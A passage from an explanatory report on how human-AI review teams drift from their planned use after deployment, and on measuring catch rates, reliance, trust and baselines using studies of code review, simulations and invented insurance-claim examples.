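One such change is off-label use, which is use for tasks or in conditions outside the concept of operations. A hospital might buy software that marks fractures on adults' X-rays and later use it on children's. Nobody then knows how accurate the AI is on the new cases, and the radiologists may misjudge when to check it because they formed their mental model of it on adults. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, warn that people can easily use highly autonomous systems beyond their intended scope, where significant failures can occur. They also describe how to validate the limits of the conditions a system can handle as an open research question. Users can therefore cross those limits without noticing.

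Higher volume reduces the time available for each case. Suppose the hypothetical review team has ten reviewers who each work 35 hours a week, and a careful check takes 15 minutes. At 1,000 cases a week, they can check every case and have 100 hours left over. At 2,000 cases, they can check only 1,400, or 70%. If a careful check finds 60% of errors and the other cases go through unchecked, the catch rate falls from 60% to 42%. The AI's errors double from 100 to 200 a week, and the number that get past the reviewers nearly triples, from 40 to 116. Halving the staff at the original volume would lower the catch rate just as much.

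Under such pressure, an organisation may stop asking people to review each output and instead have them supervise many at once. A supervisor who looks at a random 5% of cases and finds 60% of the errors in them catches only 3% of all errors. Supervisors can catch many more if an alert directs them to the cases most likely to be wrong, but the catch rate then depends on how well the alert works. The pre-release test may not have covered the alert.

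Adding a second AI system can cause emergent behaviour, which comes from the interaction of a system's parts and which no part shows alone. Suppose one AI writes software and makes an error in 10% of its changes. A second AI and a human both review each change, and each would miss 40% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, 1.6% of changes contain an error that both miss. If the human approves whatever the second AI has approved, this rises to 4%, even though both AIs and the human would still pass if tested separately.

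Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. Its recommendation changes often in response to small changes in its inputs, so controllers may start ignoring it, or may accept it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues add that a chain of such unstable systems may amplify the instability. DoD says its developmental testers should examine emergent behaviour, among other areas, and wants their results to reach the people who write the concept of employment, the military plan for how a system will be used.

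### Decided changes and practical drift

Some departures from the plan are deliberate. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", which *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites as an extreme case. Because the rule is written down, a tester can find out when it took effect and compare the team's work before and after.

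Other departures develop gradually, without anyone deciding on them. The best-known account of this is Snook's *Friendly Fire*, about the accident of 14 April 1994 in which two US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 peacekeepers on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. Snook explained the accident partly by what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The term originally described people and military units, not AI. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, defines it as unintentional, which excludes deliberate rule-breaking.

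Safety specialists also contrast work as imagined, the job as its planners picture it, with work as done, the job as people carry it out. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* discusses this contrast alongside Snook's idea of practical drift, treating written rules as the theory and practice as the action. A gap between planned and actual work can exist on the first day because the planners misunderstood the job, whereas practical drift widens the gap over time. A tester who finds a gap a year after launch can't tell whether it was there from the start or developed through drift without a record of how people first worked.

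Neither idea implies that the workers are at fault. People have to work around procedures in circumstances the procedures did not anticipate. Leemann (2011) argues in *Practical drift and writing safety rules* that overly tight procedures lead to loose behaviour. If a concept of operations demands a 15-minute check of every trivial case, reviewers will almost certainly depart from it. A shortcut that causes no visible harm then becomes the normal way of working.

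Snook explains persuasively how drift can happen, but his explanation comes from one accident that he studied afterwards. It can't show how often drift does harm, because units whose practice drifted without an accident don't get two-year investigations.

### A simulated minefield

A simulation by Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, gives a reason to doubt that small departures from the plan have small effects. In it, a ground vehicle must cross an area where some roads contain improvised explosive devices (IEDs). A drone films the road ahead, and a human or an AI classifies the road as clear or not clear, with some level of confidence. A human or an AI then chooses which road the vehicle takes, and the process repeats until the vehicle arrives. The AI is faster than the human, but its performance varies more across types of terrain.

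Singh and Szajnfarber used a simulation to compare several ways of dividing this work against all-AI and all-human baselines. In one, the human and the AI each classified the terrain they were better at. In another, the AI overrode the human's classification if it disagreed and was clearly more confident. In a third, a human had to approve the AI's classifications and took over when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. This threshold fell with each correct AI decision, to represent growing trust, and rose by 20% after the vehicle hit an IED. They also varied the map's size, the terrain, the density of IEDs and the confidence of the human and the AI, and measured travel time, path length, IEDs hit and classification errors.

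The arrangement, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map while keeping IED density and confidence the same greatly changed the relative performance of some arrangements. Mixed arrangements sometimes fell outside the range between the human-alone and AI-alone baselines, so testing only those baselines would not have shown the range of possible results.

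Map size might matter partly because of the approval rule. On a longer route, the approver sees more correct decisions between accidents, so the threshold has more time to fall and the approver lets more doubtful classifications through. A short test route would end before this happened.

In this simulation, rules written by the researchers stand in for people. Real operators might adapt to a larger map or fail in some other way. Statistical significance also means less in a simulation than in a field study, because researchers can usually make even a small difference significant with more runs. The result therefore gives no estimate of how much a real team would change. It does show that a change that looks harmless to the people who approve it can still alter which arrangement is preferable, which is enough reason to record even seemingly minor changes to the environment.

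### A software firm with a target to double output

The best recent field evidence comes from software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The official measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues traditionally review before someone merges it into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

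Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
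| Share a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The amount of unreviewed code grew more than these shares suggest. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which gave reviewers more to read in each.

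The company made some of these changes deliberately. It set the output target and, late in the period, began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The decline in written comments looks more like practical drift. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. He and colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside output targets.

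Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. A tester who measured the team a month after the announcement would have seen almost none of the eventual load on reviewers.

#### What the figures show about review quality

The company's available measures of quality stayed fairly steady. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within 14 days than to open a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

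That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns the code that reached the product and is weak evidence that reviewers still catch errors. Suppose 10% of changes have a defect and reviewers catch 60% of those, so 4% of changes go through with a defect. If the AI improves until only 5% of changes have a defect, and the reviewers' catch rate falls to 20%, the figure is still 4%. Reverts could remain flat even though reviewers had stopped doing most of their job, and the company would find out only when the AI became worse or met an unfamiliar kind of problem.

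Reverts also miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. The merge rate is no better a measure, because more lenient review would tend to raise it.

A comment is an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. Reviewers apparently did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review as the others. After the target, they also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The problem was more likely that reviewers had too much code of every kind to review. Careful review did not get faster either. Among merged changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than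 about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass this kind of review.

The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, which He and colleagues consider unusually favourable to AI. Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and this share hardly changed. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators",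 the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors were therefore already getting less review than others before AI-detection tools found any AI-written pull requests.

Automated review may relieve some of the pressure, but the evidence so far is weak. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed developers, who said AI review helped with quality and speed, but its adoption did not correlate with less difficulty keeping up. The teams under most pressure may have adopted it first, which would hide a real benefit.

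### How changing use spoiled an experiment

Changes in how people work can also invalidate the method for measuring them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). Developers listed tasks they intended to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers had started using agents that carry out whole tasks.

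The original developers' tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because developers had begun to avoid the no-AI condition. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment was therefore losing the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so not all of the reluctance came from a new dependence on AI.

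Time records also became less reliable. The experiment's measure suited people who do one task at a time, but some developers now worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was hard to say how many hours belonged to each task.

METR is changing its experimental design and considering several alternatives. More people might follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce selection among tasks, but it would discourage more people from joining and make effects harder to detect.

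An organisation that monitors its own teams can have the same problem. If it plans to compare staff with and without the AI, it should measure their unaided work early, while they are still willing and able to work that way. It should also check periodically that a "case" or an "hour of review" still means what it did in the first measurement.

### Why new uses take time to appear

To invent a new use for a tool, people have to learn what it does well, come across a problem it might solve, try it, and see that it works. Colleagues then copy them. In the company that He and colleagues studied, managers increased their output of pull requests by about 86% after adopting AI, the largest proportional rise of any group. He and colleagues think AI was letting managers who had written little code contribute more. A test that recruited only full-time programmers would not have included these managers.

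A rare off-label use is also unlikely to appear until many people use the system. Suppose each user has a 1 in 200 chance per month of coming up with a particular off-label use. Ten people in a one-week trial have roughly a 1% chance of producing it. Five hundred people using the system for six months would produce it about 15 times on average.

Even a long test can miss new uses of a system if it prevents people from experimenting. Most pre-release tests give participants a list of tasks and instructions, because the testers want comparable results. Participants who follow the instructions have no opportunity to find out what else the system can do. To find new uses, testers have to let some users choose how they work, watch what they do, and then write controlled tests for the uses that appear. Where mistakes have serious consequences, users can experiment on copies of old cases, although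 this removes the real workload that leads people to invent many of their shortcuts.

### The use audit

A use audit compares the concept of operations with what people actually do. It starts by turning the plan into statements that an observer could find false, such as "a reviewer opens the claim file before accepting the AI's recommendation". "Reviewers exercise appropriate judgement" is too vague to test this way. The audit should include at least one statement each about the user, the task, the conditions, the volume, who decides, and the fallback if the AI fails.

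When the AI's autonomy varies, the concept of operations needs more detail on who decides. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) recommends that, for human-robot teams, it define the humans' responsibilities, the levels of autonomy and the conditions for moving between them. For example, a robot that has to choose between surveying a building and helping to evacuate a civilian should ideally pass the decision to a human, and an auditor can check whether it did.

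The auditor then compares each statement with the system's logs and, since logs rarely show everything, with what an observer sees people do as they work. For each departure, the auditor records how often it happens, when it began, whether anyone decided to make the change, and whether it could affect the AI's accuracy, the acceptance rate or the catch rate.

Suppose the review team handles insurance claims and its manager orders an audit a year after launch.

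| Statement in the plan | What the auditor finds (invented) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| User: ten reviewers who have all taken the launch course | Three of the ten joined later and never took it | Crept in |
| Task: decide whether to pay a claim | Reviewers also paste the AI's reasons into letters to customers | Crept in |
| Conditions: household claims only | 140 claims a week come from small businesses | Decided by the sales department |
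| Volume: 1,000 claims a week | 1,400 a week | Decided by the claims manager |
| Who decides: a reviewer, after opening the file | Reviewers accept 22% of recommendations without opening the file | Crept in |
| Fallback: reviewers decide alone if the AI is down | In two outages, reviewers left claims until the AI came back | Crept in |

The business claims are an off-label use, and their effect on accuracy could easily be mistaken for model drift. If the AI is still right on 90% of household claims but on only 75% of business claims, its overall accuracy falls from 90% at launch to 88.5%, even though the AI itself hasn't changed. It now makes 161 errors a week instead of 100, and 35 of the 61 extra errors come from the business claims, which are a tenth of the caseload.

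If errors are spread evenly across the claims, the unopened files limit even perfect reviewers to catching 78% of them. At 15 minutes per careful check, 140 claims take a reviewer the whole 35-hour week, so workload could explain the skipped files without complacency. The manager's decision to raise the volume probably caused at least some of the skipping, which nobody decided on. Recording when each change began would help test this, since skipped files should have become more common after the volume rose.

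The letters pose a different problem. The launch tests checked only whether the AI's recommendations were correct, but a correct recommendation can come with a false reason, so the company may be sending customers false explanations of sound decisions. No existing measure of the team would reveal this. The auditor found the practice only by sitting with reviewers, because the claims system does not record what they paste into letters.

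An audit of this kind identifies departures from the plan but doesn't establish whether they do harm, and some will be improvements. For example, reviewers might have started asking a colleague to look at any claim that seems unusual. This practice isn't in the plan, but it could raise the catch rate where the AI is weakest. It belongs in the record with the other departures, so that the organisation can test it before deciding whether to adopt or forbid it.

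## Choosing measures and setting a baseline

A use audit shows where the work has departed from the plan. To find out whether a departure helped or hurt, an organisation has to measure the team and compare the result with a baseline.

### Working back from the outcome

Choosing measures starts with the result the organisation wants from the team. The hypothetical insurance team exists to pay valid claims, refuse invalid ones and do both promptly. That outcome matters most, but problems with it are slow to appear. A customer may appeal months after a wrong refusal, and a wrong payment may never be discovered.

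The company can get earlier warning by identifying what would have to go wrong before wrong decisions increase. Reviewers would have to catch fewer of the AI's errors, which could happen if they skip files, forget where the AI is weak, or lose the ability to judge a claim themselves. Any of these can happen long before the outcome changes. For example, a reviewer might forget in March that the AI struggles with small-business claims, but this may do no harm until a batch of them arrives in June.

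In teams where people and the AI exchange messages, communication can change early too. The 2022 National Academies committee describes a study by McNeese and colleagues in which the AI volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time the people also volunteered less, and the team coordinated less well.

An early measure is only useful if it predicts the outcome. The company can check this by seeing whether reviewers who score badly on the measure later let more errors through. If they don't, the company should drop the measure.

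### Accuracy and time

Of the everyday measures, team accuracy is the closest to the outcome, but it barely changes when people stop checking a good AI. The company should therefore also count uncaught errors and needless overrides, and keep the two counts separate because they have different consequences.

Time per case can reveal overload, growing skill or skipped work, but an average doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose reviewers spend 15 minutes on each file they open but accept 22% of recommendations without opening the file. The average is 11.7 minutes, the same as if they had checked every file carefully in 22% less time. The share of cases that take under a minute would distinguish skipped files from faster checking.

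Where a person has to take over when the AI fails, testers can measure out-of-the-loop recovery time, which is how long the person takes to regain control. The National Academies committee describes it as a common measure of how teams cope at or beyond the AI's limits. People who know a failure is coming will recover faster than they would during ordinary work.

### Acceptance and catch rates

The acceptance rate and the catch rate directly measure how people treat the AI's right and wrong outputs. The share of outputs that people overrule can't replace them. The two hypothetical teams below each handle 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

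| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer overrules it | 10 | 50 |
| AI wrong, reviewer catches it | 50 | 10 |
| Share of outputs overruled | 6% | 6% |
| Acceptance rate | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 10% |
| Team accuracy | 94% | 86% |

Team A is four points more accurate than the AI alone, while Team B would be more accurate if it accepted everything the AI suggested. In the earlier notation, the share overruled is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*s*. Even if the company knows *a*, it can't work out both *r* and *s* from this one equation. It also needs the right answers for at least some cases, which it can get by checking a sample later or by seeding the workload with cases whose answers are known.

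The catch rate can mislead as well, because it depends on how hard the AI's errors are to spot. Suppose the AI makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 60%. An update then removes 40 of the obvious errors. Reviewers still catch the same share of each kind, 9 of the 10 remaining obvious errors and 15 of the 50 subtle ones, but their overall catch rate falls to 40%.

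Uncaught errors have nevertheless gone down, from 40 to 36. A tester should therefore report the catch rate by type of error.

### Relative reliance

Acceptance and catch rates, even when reported separately, don't measure what the person would have decided alone. A reviewer who accepts a correct recommendation may have needed it, or may already have reached the same answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to measures that count agreement as reliance.

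Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with it by asking people for a first answer, showing them the AI's advice, and then asking for a final answer. They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two measures cover the disagreements:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, AI right)

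relative self-reliance = (first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, AI wrong)

Each bracket gives the number of cases that fit the description inside it. The table applies the formulas to the review team at launch, using invented first answers.

| AI's output | First answer | Cases | Final answer right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 750 | 750 | Left out |
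| Right | Wrong | 150 | 132 | Relative AI reliance: 88% |
| Wrong | Right | 75 | 60 | Relative self-reliance: 80% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | 0 | Left out |

These measures can separate two problems that have the same effect on the catch rate. Suppose the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. If reviewers' first answers are still right on 75 of the AI's 100 errors but they keep only 40 of those answers, relative self-reliance drops to 53%, and they are deferring to the AI too easily. If their first answers are right on only 50 and they keep 40, relative self-reliance is still 80%. Those reviewers keep their correct answers at the same rate as before but have become worse at judging claims.

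The 25 cases in the last row need a separate count, because reviewers who gradually learn to judge claims as the AI does will share more of its mistakes, and neither relative measure will show the change.

The mistake with the higher rate isn't always the more common one, because the rates can have different denominators. In the table, reviewers fail to take good advice in 12% of the relevant cases and give in to bad advice in 20%, yet the first mistake produces more wrong answers (18 against 15). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and that the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct. Those percentages alone don't show which mistake was more common. The second percentage's denominator also includes cases where the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. Calculated the same way,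 the review team's 20% would be 1.8% (15 of 825).

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. The review team's switch fraction is 65% (147 of 225). Like the override rate, it counts good and bad decisions together. Of the 147 switches, 132 corrected a mistake and 15 introduced one.

#### When nobody records a first answer

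Measuring relative reliance requires the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's advice, and many workflows never record one. For example, a reviewer may open a claim with the AI's recommendation already on the screen. Research offers limited guidance for these workflows, because 20 of the 22 studies in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* had people answer before they saw the advice. Twenty of the 22 used novices, and the review found little work on how reliance develops over time.

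On a sample of cases, an organisation could require reviewers to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice, but this changes the behaviour it wants to measure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that this requirement can reduce over-reliance. The requirement also forces a reviewer who has stopped opening files to open them. A team could therefore keep excellent relative self-reliance on the sample while its catch rate fell sharply in ordinary work. The sample is useful for learning how people weigh advice once they have formed a view, but the catch rate has to be measured in the normal workflow.

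### What people know about the AI and the situation

A tester can measure a user's mental model of the AI by showing the user a case and asking what the AI will do with it. Scores on these predictions may fall before any harm occurs, for example when a reviewer no longer expects the AI to misread business claims. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who always predicts a correct output will score 90% without knowing anything about its weaknesses. The tester should therefore include plenty of cases the AI gets wrong and score them separately.

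Asking users for an overall estimate of the AI's accuracy is quicker. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten. On average, participants thought the AI had been right on about 5.8. They estimated their own final score more accurately, at about 6.5 against a true 6.4, and so rated themselves above an AI that had outperformed them. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show that a user knows *where* the AI fails, which they need to know to decide when to check its advice.

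A tester can measure how well reviewers know the AI's limits by asking them to sort claims into those the AI handles well and those it doesn't, then comparing their answers with its record. The test should use actual claims instead of general statements, because people may recite the training course without applying it. Testers also need to revise the answer key after the AI is updated, or people who have learned the new version's limits will seem to have forgotten them.

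Situation awareness matters most in work that changes from moment to moment, such as driving or air traffic control. Self-reports measure it poorly because people who have missed something usually don't know it. A probe tests directly what people know. The tester pauses a simulation, hides the displays and asks, for instance, which aircraft is descending and what the AI is about to recommend. The pauses disrupt the task, and people who expect questions may start memorising details they would normally ignore. This measure probably adds little for a clerk with one claim open at a time.

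### Workload, trust and unaided skill

On NASA-TLX, the usual workload questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A rise in scores can be a sign of overload even while people are still keeping accuracy up. A fall is harder to interpret, because work feels easier both when the AI helps and when people stop checking it.

Trust questionnaires include the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which measures how well people feel they understand a system and how well they think it performs. These are beliefs, and people's behaviour can change while their beliefs stay the same. Between two batches of hotel reviews, He, Bharos and Gadiraju gave most participants an exercise in finding faults in the AI's advice and explanations. Those participants' accuracy then fell from 67% to 63%, and their relative AI reliance fell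 from 38% to 30%, although the statistical evidence for the drop in reliance was weaker. Their trust scores fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant, so a trust survey would not have detected the decline, whatever its cause.

Trust can also rise without a clear gain in results. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 students searched 40 simulated sites for threats. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle, which protected a soldier but took extra time. One version of the robot adopted each participant's balance between safety and speed, and another kept a fixed balance.

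| Average result | Fixed balance | Adapted to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance score | 45.9 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. Bhat and colleagues also suggest that people usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices with either version. The adapted robot recommended what they were going to do anyway. If an update had this effect on a deployed team, a manager who tracked trust, agreement and workload would report a success without good evidence that the team was doing its job better.

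Trust and workload scores are still worth collecting because they help explain changes in behaviour. If acceptance of the AI's advice falls along with trust, people may have seen the AI make mistakes. If acceptance falls while trust holds steady, a hard-to-use new screen is a more likely cause.

Unaided skill is how well people do the task without the AI. Measuring it is the most direct test for deskilling, and it indicates how the team would cope with an AI outage. One poor result doesn't prove a lasting loss of skill, though, and people may put less effort into cases they see as exercises.

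### Linking the measures

CDAO advises testers to combine behavioural data with surveys and interviews. The combination is much more useful if testers can link all three to the same person and outcome. To do this, they need to record who reviewed each case, what the AI proposed, what the reviewer decided and, eventually, the correct answer. They can then match each reviewer's survey answers to the cases that person reviewed.

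Averages can hide a large change if the data are not linked by reviewer. Suppose ten reviewers with equal caseloads all rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and catch 60% of errors. A year later, five of them rate it at 6 and catch 40%, while the other five rate it at 4 and catch 80%. Average trust is still 5 and the average catch rate is still 60%. Only the linked data show that half the team has become complacent and which reviewers to interview.

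Interviews work best when they concern particular decisions. "Why did you accept this one without opening the file?" will produce a more useful answer than "How do you use the AI?", especially if the interviewer asks it the same week. Linking answers to particular decisions may make people less candid if a manager could see what they said. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command can hold the key that connects names to responses. Bhat and colleagues asked for a trust rating after every site, which made linking easy, but few employees would put up with that during real work.

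### Taking the baseline

A baseline should cover the people who will do the work. Project managers are tempted to choose their keenest staff, which inflates the baseline and makes later results look worse by comparison. If the ten reviewers catch 60% of errors on average but the best three catch 80%, a baseline from those three will make the full team seem to have dropped 20 percentage points when nothing has changed. The sample should include both new and experienced people, with separate results for each group, so that later turnover isn't mistaken for a change in individual performance.

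The test conditions should also vary. A team that catches 60% of errors on a quiet day may catch far fewer when volume doubles or half the claims are unusual. Testing the team under both routine and stressful conditions at the start lets the company tell later whether the team has got worse or is just busier. Some test cases should also be at or beyond the AI's known limits, where people's contribution matters most.

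The tester then records details of the team that produced the figures, including the AI's version, settings and instructions, the screens people saw, and the concept of operations in force. The record should also include a first-use audit, so that nobody later mistakes a gap that existed from the start for drift.

The baseline should also include how well people do on similar cases without the AI, and how well the AI does without people. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams frequently do worse than the person or the AI acting alone. The claims reviewers' first answers were right 82.5% of the time, the AI was right 90% of the time, and together they reached 94.2%. If the combined figure later falls to 90%, the reviewers will no longer be adding any accuracy. Assigning cases to the conditions at random keeps the harder claims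 from ending up in one of them. The company should collect the figures for people alone and the AI alone before launch if it can.

### The smallest change that matters

The National Academies committee defines a measure as a scale and a metric as a threshold on that scale for judging the result. The most important threshold for monitoring is the smallest change that would justify action. It differs from a statistical alarm limit, which is used to judge whether a change is real.

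The company can derive the threshold from costs. Suppose investigating a problem and retraining the reviewers costs $10,000, and the company wants to recover that within ten weeks. Retraining must then save $1,000 a week. If each uncaught error costs $200, the smallest decline that matters is five more uncaught errors a week. When the AI makes 100 errors a week, that decline lowers the catch rate by five percentage points. If the AI improves and makes only 50, the same decline lowers it by ten points, so the company has reason to set the threshold in errors instead of percentages.

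In settings where mistakes can injure people, such a calculation leaves out too much, so whoever is accountable for safety should set the threshold. Trust and workload scores have no obvious cost per point, so they need a threshold only if the linked data show that they predict errors.

The company should set these thresholds before it sees any later results, because a manager who has already seen a six-point fall can easily find a reason to accept it. The thresholds should also apply to improvements, because a drop of five errors a week matters as much as a rise of five, and whatever caused the drop may be worth copying.

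### When to measure and when to start again

Soon after deployment, people are still learning what the AI can do, and some are on their best behaviour because the project is new, so early figures partly reflect these temporary effects. Waiting for the team to settle avoids this, but bad habits may have formed by then and become part of the baseline. There is no standard waiting period. In the studies described earlier, some drivers changed noticeably within four weeks, while the software developers' output took about nine months to double.

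Taking two baselines is safer than taking one. The first, at launch, records how people work before they form habits. The second comes when results level off, which the company might define as two successive monthly measurements that differ by less than the smallest change that matters. If the catch rate rises from 50% at launch to 60% and later falls back to 50%, only a comparison with the second baseline would show the drop.

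A baseline needs replacing when it no longer describes the same team doing the same job. This happens when the company approves a new task or a new division of work, when an update substantially changes the AI's behaviour, or when the definition of a measure changes. If possible, the tester should measure the old and new arrangements on similar cases during a short overlap, so that they can join the two series.

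A confirmed improvement also calls for a new baseline. If better training raises the catch rate from 60% to 70% and the rate then falls to 62%, the team has lost most of the gain but still scores above the old baseline.

Routinely replacing the baseline is dangerous, however, because it can hide a slow decline. Suppose the company resets its baseline every quarter and acts only on a fall of five points or more. A catch rate that drops four points each quarter will never trigger a response, even though it falls from 60% to 44% in a year. The company should save every old baseline and keep comparing the team with the earliest one that still describes the same work.

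## Collecting data in live use

A baseline is useful only if the organisation can keep collecting the same measures during real work. System logs require the least effort because the software produces them anyway, and simulator exercises require the most because they take people away from their normal work. The easier sources record what people did, but finding out whether they were right, or why they did it, usually takes more effort.

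### System logs

The log should link each reviewer to the AI's output and the final decision. It should also store the AI's version and settings, and the times when the reviewer opened the file and made the decision. The output itself should be kept because many AI systems can answer the same request differently each time, and a tester may be unable to recreate it later. The log should also show when the AI was down or gave no answer.

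Logs can reveal a change in behaviour within days. If the hypothetical claims reviewers begin accepting 30% of recommendations without opening the file, up from 22%, the log shows which reviewers and which kinds of claim account for the rise, but not whether those recommendations were right. Logs also measure attention poorly, since a reviewer who opens a file and leaves the desk for ten minutes looks the same as one who spends ten minutes reading it.

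Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs among the barriers in their NIST report on monitoring deployed AI. For example, an insurer may hold its reviewers' decisions while the AI's supplier holds the recommendations. When the two sets of records are joined, those that fail to match are rarely a random sample. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors a week and reviewers catch 60, but they pass 20 of those to a senior colleague who works in a separate system. If the tester loses these 20 cases when joining the records, the catch rate appears to be 50% (40 of 80) instead of 60%. Giving each case one identifier that every system stores solves most of this problem, as long as someone also counts the unmatched records.

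Participants in the NIST workshops thought that organisations learn too little from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back automatically. An organisation can address this by picking a few log measures that match statements in the use audit, such as the share of unopened files, and making one person responsible for reading them every week. Participants also warned of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easiest to get. Work that staff do with AI on personal accounts never appears in the employer's logs, so a tester has to ask about it or watch for it.

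### Delayed outcomes and expert re-review

The company sometimes learns later whether the team was right, such as when a customer appeals against a refusal or investigators find fraud in a paid claim. To use these outcomes, the company has to match each one to the logged decision and compare decisions after the same amount of time. If appeals can take six months to arrive, last month's decisions will seem better than last year's because fewer customers have had time to appeal. Counting only appeals that arrive within 60 days of a decision removes this bias, but the company then has to wait 60 days for each result.

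The outcome data are also one-sided, because appeals reveal hardly any wrong payments. If the company treats every unchallenged decision as correct, it will overstate the team's accuracy, and later data will not correct the error.

When outcomes are late or missing, the best solution is to have an expert re-review a random sample of claims. The expert decides each claim without seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, since either could sway the expert's judgment. Comparing all three decisions gives the AI's accuracy, the acceptance rate and the catch rate within days.

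Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to have them re-review a larger share of the cases where errors are most common. At launch, the claims team overrules 78 AI recommendations a week and accepts 922. An expert could re-review all 78 and a random tenth of the accepted ones, about 170 claims in total. The expert would find the 60 AI errors the team caught and about four that it missed. Because only a tenth of the accepted claims were sampled, those four represent about 40 missed errors, so the team caught 60 of about 100, a catch rate of 60%. Without scaling up the four, the catch rate would appear to be 94% (60 of 64).

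Experts also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 3% of the 882 correct recommendations that reviewers accepted, they would report about 26 false errors, compared with 40 real uncaught ones. A second expert should therefore confirm each apparent error before it counts. In some kinds of work, even two experts can't establish the truth. Re-review then measures only whether the team agrees with the experts, and there's no good substitute for knowing the correct answer.

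A second AI could reduce the work of re-review. NIST participants asked how human labelling should be combined with a model acting as judge. The safest arrangement is for experts to keep reviewing a random sample, along with extra cases suggested by the model. A model with the same blind spots as the first AI would miss its mistakes, and only the random sample would reveal them.

### Seeded cases

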